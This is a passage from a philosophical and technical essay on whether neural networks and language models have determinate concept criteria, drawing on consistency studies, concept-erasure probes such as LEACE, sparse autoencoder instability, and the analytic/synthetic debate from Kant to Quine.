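The failures don't prove that the models had a second criterion, because a model may have the criterion it states and fail to apply it. Someone who can define a prime number may still say that 91 is prime, overlooking that it is 7 × 13. Similarly, a model may write a slant rhyme because it has to work out from text alone how words sound. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of failures that they think no person who understood the concept would make. These examples show that some of the failures are strange, but not how many.

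Another of their experiments distinguishes a constant but unusual criterion from one that varies. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then classified it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 did so only about 2% of the time, although it misclassified other people's examples almost as often as GPT-4o did. DeepSeek-R1 may therefore have applied a fairly constant criterion that differed from the one behind the human labels. But a model asked for an example probably produces a typical one, such as a robin for "bird", so consistent answers give little evidence of where the concept's boundary lies.

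Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, ran similar tests on ten models, the newest from late 2025, and 491 concepts. They scored how often a model agreed with itself, with 0 for chance and 1 for always. The average was 0.89 when the models had produced a valid example, 0.67 when they had produced an invalid one, and 0.60 when they had listed several true examples. For a yes-or-no question, 0.89 corresponds to agreement in about 94% of cases and 0.60 to 80%. Some of the disagreement was random. When they repeated 200 of the tests five times each, an average of 92% of the runs gave the most common verdict. Some of the agreement may also be spurious, because they could not fully separate it from a tendency to answer "yes".

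A model can also be consistent with itself and still be wrong. In the same study, the more self-consistent models reproduced more of the medical errors in a set that doctors had confirmed as errors. This relationship held across models but not across concepts within one model, and it is fairly weak evidence because the study covered only ten models.

### Definitions under repair

The definition may also change. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 propose a counterexample to a definition and another copy repair the definition. Each run lasted ten rounds, and they did six runs for each of 20 concepts. Another model then recorded which conditions each definition contained. The requirement that an expert understand principles, rather than only know things, appeared and disappeared about four times in each run. By contrast, the definitions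 of "to forgive" almost always required giving up resentment.

This doesn't establish that Claude's criterion for "expert" kept changing. The model doing the repairs had instructions to fix whatever the counterexample exposed, and many counterexamples were bad. In a sample of 60 counterexamples, five human raters accepted 32% on average, while Claude accepted 60%. Some repairs therefore probably addressed faults that didn't exist.

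The disagreements between Claude and the raters are better evidence about criteria. Claude counted children's make-believe with no fixed rules as a game, but four of the five raters did not. Like the unicorn in Carnap's example, this is a case we can describe where two criteria give different results.

*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports that models can tell when a technical term appears in the wrong context but don't reliably judge definitions of it, so defining a term isn't always easier for a model than using it. An examiner therefore can't assume that a model's stated definition is closer to its criterion than its use of the word is, or the reverse.

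In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) removed this uncertainty about definitions by giving models the rule to apply. Their rules had nested exceptions. For example, a visitor might need a permit unless she is a resident, but that exception might lapse if she has been abroad for a year. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right answer in 61 of 68 scenarios about an invented law on certifying spacecraft. The researchers repeated the seven failed scenarios ten times each and got no correct answers.

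These errors were regular, so on those scenarios the model behaved as if it were following a definite rule slightly different from the one it had received, not guessing. A longer prompt meant to correct the errors moved the boundary in the other direction. Wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but 20 wrongful acceptances appeared, and accuracy fell from 90% to 65%.

By April, the model failed only one of the 68 scenarios with the original prompt, although its name and version had not changed. Simpson and colleagues work for a company developing software that competes with language models at this task, and they designed the scenarios to be hard, so their error rates don't show how often the model fails in ordinary use. But the unannounced change means that a criterion an outside examiner finds in March may no longer apply in April, even if the model has the same name.

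### Changes that should make no difference

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, in a way people would consider irrelevant, to change the network's output. In a standard case, faint noise added to an image changes a classifier's answer from "panda" to "gibbon".

A simplified calculation shows how such a small alteration can have so large an effect. Suppose a picture consists of 100,000 numbers between 0 and 1, and the score for "gibbon" is a weighted sum in which every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each number by 0.004, about one shade out of 256, is invisible. If every change goes in the direction that raises the score, the total effect is

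$$100{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.004 = 4$$

If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by only about 0.01. So an examiner who adds random noise to pictures could conclude that the classifier is stable, even though someone who knows the weights can easily change its answer. A real network often behaves like a single weighted sum over a small range of inputs, though it isn't one.

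A classifier's criterion stays the same when someone adds adversarial noise to a picture. The noise doesn't change the weights, so the pixels must still meet the same condition to get the label "panda". But a description of that condition such as "looks like a panda", which may have been accurate for every ordinary photograph, is no longer accurate for the altered picture. An examiner who describes a criterion in everyday words therefore needs to specify the range of inputs for which the description holds.

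Language models are sensitive to irrelevant changes in wording and order. *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025) tests whether models can tell if an item belongs to a given set, and finds that their answers can change when the set's members are listed in a different order. This is a clear case because the correct criterion is exact. The number 7 belongs to the set {3, 7, 9} regardless of the order. If a model answers "yes" for one order and "no" for another, set membership can't be the condition for its "yes", even if its response to every possible prompt is definite.

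*The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) gives a stranger example. A model may judge it plausible that a person is breathing but implausible that a dentist is. No human criterion for plausibility would allow this, since anything true of every person is true of every dentist.

Unfamiliar inputs may also affect a network's internal representations. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) found that familiar concepts produced coherent representations in the image networks it examined, but unfamiliar or altered concepts did not. An examiner who has confirmed the criterion for "cat" on ordinary cats therefore has little reason to expect it to apply in the same way to Waismann's gigantic cat.

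### Whether a network reuses the parts of a concept

A network may give consistent answers but compute them differently in each context. Jerry Fodor held that consistent answers are not enough for having concepts. For example, someone who knows that turtles are slower than rabbits and that rabbits are slower than Ferraris can infer that turtles are slower than Ferraris only by using the same concept "rabbit" in both premises.

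In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) turned several of Fodor's requirements into experiments. They made pictures in 18 classes with invented names such as "dax" and "blick". Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes, and a clean or fuzzy outline. A class might consist of ovals with fuzzy outlines in a horizontal row.

To test grounding, the researchers changed one of these properties, kept the rest of the picture the same, and checked whether the predicted name changed accordingly. To test reuse, they trained a probe to recognise "horizontal" in some classes and checked whether it worked in others. To test modularity, they removed "horizontal" from the activations and checked whether "oval" and "fuzzy" remained readable. For the causal test, this removal also had to stop the system from naming the horizontal classes correctly,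 while leaving it able to name the rest.

The networks did well on grounding, reuse and modularity, but not on the causal test. The success on reuse is direct evidence that criteria stay the same, at least for simple shapes, because a single probe worked in classes it had not been trained on. The causal failure is harder to interpret because Lovering and Pavlick removed only the direction that best separated the examples of a concept, and they acknowledge that newer removal methods would probably give different results. The networks may also have held the same information in several places, as with the 37 units that matched "aeroplane".

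### Two ways to locate gender in BERT

Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, show how much can depend on the method. They define four measures for a concept subspace. For a subspace that is supposed to carry gender, with profession as the other concept, the measures are as follows:

- Retention is how accurately a probe predicts gender from the part of the activations inside the subspace.
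- Leakage is how accurately a probe predicts gender from what remains after removing the subspace.
- Purity is how often a probe fails when it tries to predict profession from inside the subspace.
- Interference is how often a probe fails to predict profession after removal of the subspace.

Ideally, retention and purity are high while leakage and interference are low. Naowarat and colleagues call high retention with low leakage "containment". They mean that a subspace holds all of the information about a concept, not that one concept includes another, as "dog" includes "animal".

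They applied the measures to BERT, an older language model, using short biographies labelled with one of two genders and one of 28 professions. They found the subspace using either logistic regression, an ordinary linear probe whose weights give the directions, or LEACE, which Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023 to erase a concept from activations.

LEACE looks for every direction in which the activations vary together with the labels. Suppose $z$ is 1 for women and 0 for men, $p$ is the share of women, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average activations for women and men. Then

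$$\text{Cov}(h, z) = p(1-p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

LEACE removes everything in the activations that varies with the label, which makes the average activation the same for both genders. Any linear score $\phi^{\top}h$ then has the same average for both groups, and a linear probe trained on the same data can do no better than always guessing the more common gender. LEACE also uses the overall variation in the activations to make this change while altering them as little as possible.

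The table gives the results in percent. "Ideal" is the best possible value for each measure, which is what a probe achieves either on the complete activations or by always guessing the most common label.

| Concept | Method | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| Gender | LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| Gender | Ideal | 99.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
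| Profession | Regression | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| Profession | LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
| Profession | Ideal | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |

Regression and LEACE each found a single line from which a probe could read gender with 99.3% accuracy. A probe could still read gender with 98.7% accuracy after the regression line was removed, but with only 58.6% accuracy, not far above guessing, after the LEACE line was removed.

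Two lines can each carry the whole concept because the activations may contain the same information more than once. Suppose a layer produces two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and both are 1 for women and 0 for men. The line along $h_1$ separates the groups perfectly, and so does the diagonal line, along which $h_1$ and $h_2$ increase together. Both lines therefore have the same retention. Removing the line along $h_1$ leaves $h_2$, which separates the groups equally well, while removing the diagonal leaves only $h_1 - h_2$, which is zero for everyone. Only leakage reveals the second copy. Even low leakage doesn't show that BERT uses the line, since all four measures concern only what a probe can read.

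The effects of removal were also asymmetrical. Removing LEACE's gender line raised the error rate for profession only from 25.3% to 26.5%, while removing its profession subspace raised the error rate for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. The profession subspace has more dimensions and overlaps with gender, but anyone who tested only the removal of gender would have missed the overlap.

The choice of data also matters. LEACE guarantees zero leakage only on the data used to find the subspace. Naowarat and colleagues found leakage on new data, and it was worse in HuBERT, a network that processes speech. They located a subspace for speaker identity using 40 speakers and tested it on 40 others. Retention was 48.9%, compared with 79.9% for the complete activations, and leakage was 54.4%, where guessing would give 2.7%. When they used 1,172 speakers and 500 dimensions, retention rose to 77.4% and leakage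 fell to 6.9%, but the larger subspace also carried a lot of information about which speech sounds the person was making. At least for speaker identity, the subspace found for a concept may partly reflect the examples used to find it.

### Training an autoencoder twice

A sparse autoencoder doesn't depend on labels, but it can still learn different features each time it is trained. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, showed this by training pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting values. The language model stayed the same, so any difference between the features had to come from the autoencoders.

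Each autoencoder stores two directions for a feature, one for detecting it and one for rebuilding the activation. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two autoencoders twice, once using each kind of direction. Each time, they made the paired directions as similar as possible overall and gave no feature more than one partner. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both directions. That is not a strict standard, since cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.

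Two autoencoders from separate training runs on a small model, with about 33,000 features each, had 42% of their features in common. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per autoencoder, the overlap was only 30%. Even when nine autoencoders were compared for the small model, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

Many of these unmatched features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.865. The closest feature in the other autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words. Features that appeared in more runs had better descriptions on average, but a single run could still miss a condition that is easy to describe.

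Some older autoencoder designs also gave more stable features, and earlier studies of small dictionaries had found more than 90% of features in common. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries reduced the overlap and longer training increased it. They concluded that a set of features is a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

Changing the size of the dictionary also raises doubt about whether features are basic units. Patrick Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that they are not, partly because a second autoencoder, trained on the features themselves, can split them into others. For example, it split a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The number of concepts an examiner finds therefore depends partly on the size of dictionary the examiner chooses. But a feature that can be split can still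 have a definite criterion, just as "bachelor" does even though it divides into "unmarried" and "man".

An autoencoder's features also depend on how much data it is trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens (roughly word-sized pieces of text). In one design, using a Gemma model, 2% of the features closely matched those of the full-data autoencoder after training on 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Yet the autoencoder trained on the smallest sample rebuilt the activations almost as well as the one trained on the full data. Two autoencoders may therefore rebuild activations about equally well but have very different features.

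### Two explanations of the same network

Explanations of a whole network may not be unique for a similar reason. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. They found that several algorithms could fit the same network, even under interventions, and that one algorithm could fit different parts of the same network.

A network with two neurons shows how this can happen. Its inputs $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, and it should answer "yes" when exactly one of them is 1:

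$$h_1 = \max(0, a+b), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, a+b-1), \qquad \text{score} = h_1 - 2h_2$$

The network outputs "yes" if the score is above 0.5. The neuron $h_2$ is active only when both inputs are 1. One examiner might say that $h_1$ counts how many inputs are 1, and another that it detects whether at least one input is 1. Both examiners can explain the network's outputs, since "exactly one" means "at least one, but not both".

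Swapping values between inputs doesn't settle the disagreement if the examiners look only at the answer. For example, they can take $h_1 = 2$ from the case where both inputs are 1 and insert it where only one input is 1. The score rises from 1 to 2, and the answer is still "yes", as both explanations predict. Every other such swap also gives an answer that fits both. But the examiners can tell the explanations apart if they look at the score, because it depends on whether $h_1$ is 1 or 2. Whether an explanation is unique can therefore depend on how much of the network's behaviour it must account for.

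### One structure or several?

One reply to these results is that the different descriptions capture the same underlying structure. Ghosh and colleagues report two findings that support this for autoencoders. Lan and colleagues found that the spaces spanned by autoencoder features are similar, even across different language models. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features that vary between runs carry little of the information needed to rebuild activations or make predictions, and that these features cluster in small subspaces that do reappear. Two autoencoders may therefore be using different directions to describe the same subspace.

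If so, the plane is a stable fact about the network, but the criteria of the individual features may not be. Suppose one autoencoder has a feature that is active when $h_1 > 0$, and another has a feature that is active when $h_1 + h_2 > 0$. An input with $h_1 = -1$ and $h_2 = 2$ activates only the second, so the features have different extensions, even though both belong to the same plane and each autoencoder may describe every point on it accurately. Agreement about the subspace therefore shows that there is some common structure, but an examiner can't tell from it which condition is the network's criterion.

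An examiner can ask whether the descriptions disagree about anything testable. The two lines for gender do, because removing a line that holds all the information would leave none behind. In that case, the regression line is an incomplete description, and the examiner need not call the concept indeterminate. If the examiner can translate two descriptions into each other and both give the same condition, they differ only in notation, like a distance given in miles or kilometres.

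The criteria would be truly indeterminate if two descriptions assigned different criteria to the same part of the network but agreed about every input and intervention, and nothing in the network favoured either one. With autoencoders, an examiner could look in the rest of the network for evidence that favours one description. If later layers respond to $h_1$ and ignore $h_2$, the examiner has a reason to prefer the feature that is active when $h_1 > 0$. If they respond equally well to any direction in the plane, there is no such reason to prefer either feature.

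Training runs may also differ because training stopped before it found the best solution. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, with enough data, two autoencoders will learn matching features if training comes close to the best possible solution and all the best solutions have the same features, apart from their order. If only the first condition fails, better training should make the features converge. But when the best solutions have different features, two autoencoders can both be as good as possible and still not match.

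The evidence doesn't yet show which condition fails in practice. The rise in matching features from 2% to 29% suggests that a shortage of data causes some of the disagreement. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between their autoencoders to the many solutions, short of the best one, that training can settle on. But nobody has shown that the share of matching features would approach 100% if training found the best solution.

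## What does it mean for one concept's criteria to include another's?

Kant called a judgment analytic if its predicate adds nothing to the concept of its subject, and synthetic if it adds something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003), his example of an analytic judgment was "All bodies are extended". We can't think of a body without thinking of something that takes up space, so the concept "body" already contains "extended". He called "All bodies are heavy" synthetic. If "dog" contains "animal" in the same way that "body" contains "extended", then "Dogs are animals" is analytic.

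Kant described two ways to find out what a concept contains, and they don't always give the same answer. One is to deny a judgment and see whether a contradiction follows. The philosopher Jerrold Katz pointed out that this test is too broad. "Bachelors are unmarried or the moon is blue" follows from "Bachelors are unmarried", so denying it leads to a contradiction, but the concept "bachelor" contains nothing about the moon. The other way is to notice what one thinks in thinking the concept. Frege and others objected that this includes mere associations. Many people can't think of Columbus without thinking of the discovery of America, though it isn't part of what the name means. This test can also miss part of a concept, since someone can think of a circle without noticing that its curvature is constant.

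### Truth in every possible case

Carnap replaced the metaphor of containment with a test over possible cases. He used state-descriptions, each of which assigns true or false to every basic statement of a language. If the only basic statements are "John is a bachelor" and "John is married", there are four state-descriptions. A statement is analytic if it is true under every state-description.

Quine pointed out in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* that one of these descriptions makes John a married bachelor. "No bachelor is married" is false under that description, so the test classifies it as synthetic. The test works only if the basic statements are independent of one another, and "This is a dog" and "This is an animal" are not supposed to be independent. Carnap dealt with the problem in 1952 by adding meaning postulates, such as

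$$\forall x\,(\text{Dog}(x) \rightarrow \text{Animal}(x))$$

and counting only the state-descriptions that satisfy them. Whoever designs the language decides which postulates to adopt. That is a reasonable answer for an invented language, but nobody chooses postulates for a trained network, so an examiner would have to discover them.

### What a word means and what everyone believes

Quine argued that nobody had found a principled line between what belongs to a word's meaning and what everyone believes about the thing. "No bachelor is married" becomes a truth of logic if we replace "bachelor" with "unmarried man", but this assumes that the two expressions are synonyms, and a dictionary only reports that they are. Quine considered defining synonyms as expressions that can replace each other without making a true sentence false. But in a language without words such as "necessarily", "creature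 with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" pass this test as long as they apply to the same creatures. Adding "necessarily" would separate them, but Quine thought that we understand this use of the word only if we already understand "analytic" (true by meaning alone).

Quine proposed instead that we test our beliefs against experience as a group. When an observation conflicts with them, we can keep any belief by changing enough of the others, and we can give up any belief, even a law of logic. On this view, "Dogs are animals" differs from "Dogs bark" only in how much else we would have to change if we gave it up. If Quine is right, Karl's answer to Carnap's linguist about a cold-blooded horse shows only which of his beliefs he is more willing to give up.

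Paul Grice and Peter Strawson's *In Defense of a Dogma* (1956) replied that people who use the words "analytic" and "synthetic" largely agree on how to classify sentences they have not seen classified, so the words must mark some difference. They also thought Quine's standard for explaining a word was too strict. It may be impossible to define "true", "false" and "statement" without using other words from the same group, but few people would conclude that those words are meaningless.

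Grice and Strawson explained the difference with two claims about a neighbour's three-year-old. If someone says that the child understands Russell's theory of types, a difficult piece of logic, we don't believe it, but we know what would convince us. If someone says that the child is an adult, and insists that this is neither a figure of speech nor a report of freakish growth, we don't understand the claim. Grice and Strawson accepted that we might one day reject any sentence, either because we found it to be false or because its words had changed their meaning. The distinction between analytic and synthetic needs only the difference between these two reasons.

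Grice and Strawson's reply makes it hard to believe that there is no distinction at all, but it doesn't settle which side "Dogs are animals" is on. We can follow Putnam's story in which cats turn out to be robots, and we know what evidence would support a similar story about dogs, even though "My neighbour's dog is not an animal" sounds at first like the claim that the child is an adult. Grice and Strawson allowed that for some statements, particularly in science, it may be pointless to ask which kind they are, and "Dogs are animals" could be one of these.

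### The same training for both kinds of truth

Language models learn claims that are supposedly true by meaning and ordinary claims about the world from the same text. The standard example of an ordinary claim is "Brown cows are dangerous", which Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore used in 1991 against theories that identify a word's meaning with the inferences it supports. Someone may infer danger from "brown cow", but that inference comes from neither "brown" nor "cow", so Fodor and Lepore held that danger can't be part of what the phrase means.

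Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that this objection has little force against language models. A model receives both "All bachelors are unmarried" and "Brown cows are dangerous" as text, with nothing to indicate which is true by meaning, and learns both by the same mechanism. They conclude that the two sentences are not fundamentally different.

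The conclusion is too strong, because the same mechanism can produce different results from different text. Gentle brown cows appear in ordinary stories, while married bachelors appear mostly in jokes and in philosophers' examples of contradictions. A model could learn to treat the two sentences differently from this alone, though whether models do so is an empirical question.

Amouhadi (2026), in *When the Pure Reasoner Meets the Impossible Object*, retrained one copy of a Llama model on 950 tautologies and definitions, such as "Every dog is a canine", and another on 110 statements that an invented object was both a square and a circle. The model called the object just a square or just a circle in 3.6% of trials before retraining, and in 30.8% after training on the contradiction. This shows something about the effects of training on contradictions, but not whether a model separates meaning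 from fact, because a contradiction is not a synthetic truth and the two copies also differed in how much they were trained and at what rate.

For a network with fixed weights, an examiner can avoid part of the dispute, because inclusion depends only on which inputs meet which criteria, not on whether the connection is true by definition. If the network would classify any picture it classifies as a horse as warm-blooded too, then "horse" includes "warm-blooded" for that network, even if we would call this a belief about horses.

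Quine's difficulty comes back when a model's use of a word changes. Suppose that after more training a language model still applies "dog" to the same things but denies that they are animals. The examiner has to decide whether to call this a new concept or a new opinion, and nothing in the weights distinguishes the two. A prompt can have a similar effect. Given one in which all dogs have turned out to be robots, the model may keep calling them dogs but stop calling them animals. Inclusion then fails if the examiner counts such prompts as possible inputs, but may hold otherwise.

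### Sums of features or a web of words

Inclusion would be easy to explain if "animal" were part of the meaning of "dog". Katz and Fodor proposed in 1963 that word meanings are built from simpler ones. Sparse autoencoders suggest a modern version of this theory, because they rewrite a network's activations as sums of features. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) calls this version the feature composition view. On this view, "king" might be the sum of "masculine", "royal", "leader" and "head of family". In a sentence about a toy lion, the network might remove "ferocious" from its representation of "lion" and add "cuddly".

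Fodor later gave up the theory, partly because of colours. If part of the meaning of "red" is being coloured, the rest must be whatever distinguishes red from other colours. But anything with that distinguishing feature is already red, and therefore coloured, so the first part is redundant. If features vary in strength, it is also hard to say what "king" would mean with half as much "royal".

Grindrod also argues that rebuilding an activation from features does not show that the features are parts of a meaning. If we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, the same column could help to rebuild many different words, but it would tell us nothing about their meanings. The features that autoencoders find don't look much like basic meanings either. In one small model, four features accounted for most of the activation on the word "growing" in a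 sentence from *Moby-Dick*. The strongest responded to forms of the word "grow", which left little of the meaning for the others. A random sample of 25 features from a Gemma model included ones for salt, roofs, air conditioning and sports injuries.

Grindrod prefers holism, the view that words get their meaning from their relations to one another. Language models place words with similar meanings close together in the space of activations. Fodor and Lepore had objected that two words may be close in one such space and far apart in another, so it is unclear which space gives their meaning. Grindrod responds by comparing each word's nearest neighbours instead of its position. Two spaces with different numbers of dimensions capture the same meaning for "dog" to the extent that "dog" has the same neighbours in both. On this view, features would also get their meaning from their relations to everything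 else in the space.

These arguments count against a vocabulary of basic meanings, but inclusion doesn't require one. "Animal" could be part of a network's representation of "dog" whether or not "animal" had simpler parts of its own. Holism has trouble expressing inclusion because the links in Grindrod's web have no direction. "Dog" is as close to "animal" as "animal" is to "dog", even though every dog is an animal but not every animal is a dog. To account for inclusion, a holist has to add one-way relations, such as the inference from "dog" to "animal".

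### Four relations an examiner could measure

Someone who says that a network's concept $A$ includes its concept $B$ could have any of four relations in mind:

- Factual inclusion: there is no actual case of $A$ without $B$. Every actual input that meets the criterion for $A$ also meets the criterion for $B$.
- Inclusion: there is no possible case of $A$ without $B$. The same holds for every input the network can accept.
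- Parthood: the network's representation of $B$ is part of its representation of $A$.
- Reliance: the network uses its representation of $B$ when it applies $A$, so that removing $B$ from the activations would change whether $A$ applies, at least for some inputs.

One concept can factually include another even when its criteria do not include the other's. Suppose a network reports which organs it finds in scans of animals. If every real animal with a heart also has a kidney, and the network makes no mistakes, it will never report a heart without a kidney on a complete scan of a real animal. But if someone edits the kidneys out of a scan and the network still reports a heart, then the criteria for "has a heart" do not include those for "has a kidney", however many unedited scans suggested that they did.

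The same network might rely on kidneys without inclusion. Let $s$ be the strength of its evidence for a heart-shaped organ and $k$ the strength of its evidence for kidneys, and suppose that it reports a heart when

$$2s + k > 2$$

On a blurred scan with $s = 0.8$ and $k = 1$, the total is 2.6 and the network reports a heart. Without the kidneys, the total would be 1.6 and the network wouldn't report a heart, so it relies on the kidneys on this scan. On a clear scan with $s = 1.5$, it reports a heart even when $k$ is zero.

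Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how a language model completes "The capital of the state that contains Dallas is". As Grindrod describes it, a feature for Texas becomes active and makes "Austin" more likely. The model relies on "Texas" to produce "Austin", but that doesn't make being in Texas a condition for using the name "Austin", which also belongs to a town in Minnesota.

Strengthening a feature gives weaker evidence that a model relies on it than removing it does, because reliance concerns how the model uses the feature at ordinary activation levels. Adly Templeton and colleagues (2024) strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude until the model identified itself as the bridge, but Grindrod notes that such effects require levels the feature would not normally reach.

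One concept can also include another without having it as a part or relying on it. Suppose a "red" detector responds to light between 630 and 700 nanometres, and a "visible" detector to light between 380 and 750. Anything that sets off the first also sets off the second, so "red" includes "visible". But the "red" detector only compares the wavelength with 630 and 700. It does not represent visibility, and disconnecting the "visible" detector would not affect it. Similarly, "red" can include "coloured" without being "coloured" plus something else.

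Whether one concept is part of another is harder to determine because it depends on how the examiner divides up the activations. Grindrod imagines a small autoencoder with features for circles, squares, red, blue and green. It represents a blue square with two features, "blue" and "square". A larger autoencoder might have six features, one for each combination of shape and colour, and represent a blue square with just one. "Blue" is part of "blue square" in the smaller autoencoder but not in the larger one, even if both rebuild the activations equally well.

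Even when the examiner has settled on the parts of a concept's direction, the concept's criteria may not include the criteria for those parts. Suppose a layer produces two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$. The direction for "animal" is $(1, 0)$, and the direction for "dog" is $(1, 1)$, which is the "animal" direction plus $(0, 1)$. Each concept applies when its score is above 1. The activation $(0, 2)$ scores 2 for "dog" but 0 for "animal", so it counts as a dog that isn't an animal. The animal score contributes to the dog score, but a large enough second number can push the dog score above 1 even when the animal score is 0.

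### When one cut-off lies inside another

This failure doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Suppose that

$$A \text{ applies} \iff w_A \cdot h > a, \qquad B \text{ applies} \iff w_B \cdot h > b$$

where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are directions, neither of them all zeros, and $a$ and $b$ are cut-offs. (The product $w_A \cdot h$ is the same kind of score as $\phi^{\top}h$.) A linear probe with a cut-off has this form, and so does a feature of a standard sparse autoencoder, which is active when its score passes a threshold. Each condition picks out a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. If $h$ can be any list of numbers, $A$ lies inside $B$ only when

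$$w_B = \lambda w_A \text{ for some } \lambda > 0, \quad \text{and} \quad b \leq \lambda a$$

To see why, suppose first that the two directions lie along different lines. Subtracting from $w_B$ the part that lies along $w_A$ leaves

$$u = w_B - \frac{w_A \cdot w_B}{w_A \cdot w_A}\, w_A$$

which is not zero and is at right angles to $w_A$. Take any activation $h$ to which $A$ applies, and move it a distance $t$ times $u$ in the opposite direction:

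$$w_A \cdot (h - tu) = w_A \cdot h, \qquad w_B \cdot (h - tu) = w_B \cdot h - t\,(u \cdot u)$$

The score for $A$ stays the same, while the score for $B$ falls as $t$ grows and eventually drops below $b$, so $A$ applies and $B$ doesn't. If the two directions are opposite, moving along $w_A$ raises the score for $A$ and lowers the score for $B$ without limit, so inclusion fails again. Inclusion therefore requires them to point the same way. Then $B$ applies when $w_A \cdot h > b/\lambda$, and $A$ implies this exactly when $b/\lambda \leq a$, which is the condition on the cut-offs.

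This arrangement suits concepts on a single scale, such as "boiling" and "hot", where the child just has a stricter cut-off than the parent. It doesn't work for kinds of animal, because if "dog" and "cat" both lay inside "animal", all three would have the same direction and differ only in their cut-offs. Then either every dog would be a cat or every cat would be a dog.

One concept can include another even if their directions differ, as long as no input produces an activation that violates the inclusion. Suppose "animal" applies when $h_1 > 1$ and "dog" when $h_2 > 1$. These directions are at right angles, but if every input gives activations with $0 \leq h_2 \leq h_1$, then "animal" applies whenever "dog" does. An examiner could intervene to set the activation to $(0, 2)$, where "dog" applies and "animal" doesn't. The inclusion would still hold, because it concerns only the activations that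 inputs can produce. But if the examiner has only seen that $h_2$ never exceeds $h_1$ on a sample of photographs, the evidence supports factual inclusion at most.

When two directions are nearly the same, the points in $A$ but outside $B$ may be very far from the origin. Suppose the directions are the unit vectors $w_A = (1, 0)$ and $w_B = (0.9998, 0.0175)$, which are one degree apart, and the cut-offs are 10 for $A$ and 5 for $B$. The nearest such points are then more than 280 units from the origin. If the network's activations never get that large, $A$ lies inside $B$ in practice, although it doesn't in the whole space.

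The other way to get inclusion with different directions is to make $A$ a conjunction:

$$A \text{ applies} \iff w_A \cdot h > a \text{ and } w_B \cdot h > b$$

Since the second condition is the condition for $B$, inclusion holds for every activation, whatever the directions are. "Dog" and "cat" can both include the animal condition and share nothing else. A conjunction can also guarantee $B$ without listing it. For example, $h_1 > 1$ and $h_2 > 1$ together guarantee $h_1 + h_2 > 2$. An examiner who trains one linear probe for "dog" could miss a conjunction, because the probe returns a single half-space even when the network combines two conditions in a later layer. The network's own criterion for "dog" may therefore lie inside the half-space for "animal" even if the probe's half-space extends outside it.

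## Does the geometry of a language model show which concepts include which?

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* that each concept has a vector in the space of activations, and that when a broader concept includes a narrower one, the difference between their vectors is perpendicular to the broader concept's vector. If so, an examiner could check for inclusion by measuring angles, without asking the model anything.

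### A vector for "animal"

The proposal concerns the last stage of a language model's computation. The earlier layers turn a text $x$ into a final list of numbers, $\ell(x)$. The model also stores a list of the same length, $g(y)$, for every word or piece of a word $y$ that it can output. This is the word's unembedding vector. The probability that $y$ comes next depends on the product of the two:

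$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\ell(x) \cdot g(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\ell(x) \cdot g(y'))}$$

Adding a vector $p$ to $\ell(x)$ changes the logarithm of the odds of "dog" against "cat" by $p \cdot (g(\text{dog}) - g(\text{cat}))$.

Park and colleagues ask what $p$ would have to be like to carry "animal" and nothing else. Adding it should make animal words more likely than other words, but it shouldn't favour dogs over cats. So $p \cdot g(\text{dog})$ must equal $p \cdot g(\text{cat})$, and the same goes for every other pair of animal words. With a suitable choice of origin, all the remaining words score zero. If we also choose the length of $p$ to match the animal words' common score, then

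$$p \cdot g(y) = \begin{cases} |p|^2 & \text{if } y \text{ is an animal word} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Now let $c$ be the vector for "mammal". A mammal is as much an animal as a dog is, so $c$ should have the same animal score as the word "dog":

$$c \cdot p = |p|^2, \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad (c - p) \cdot p = 0$$

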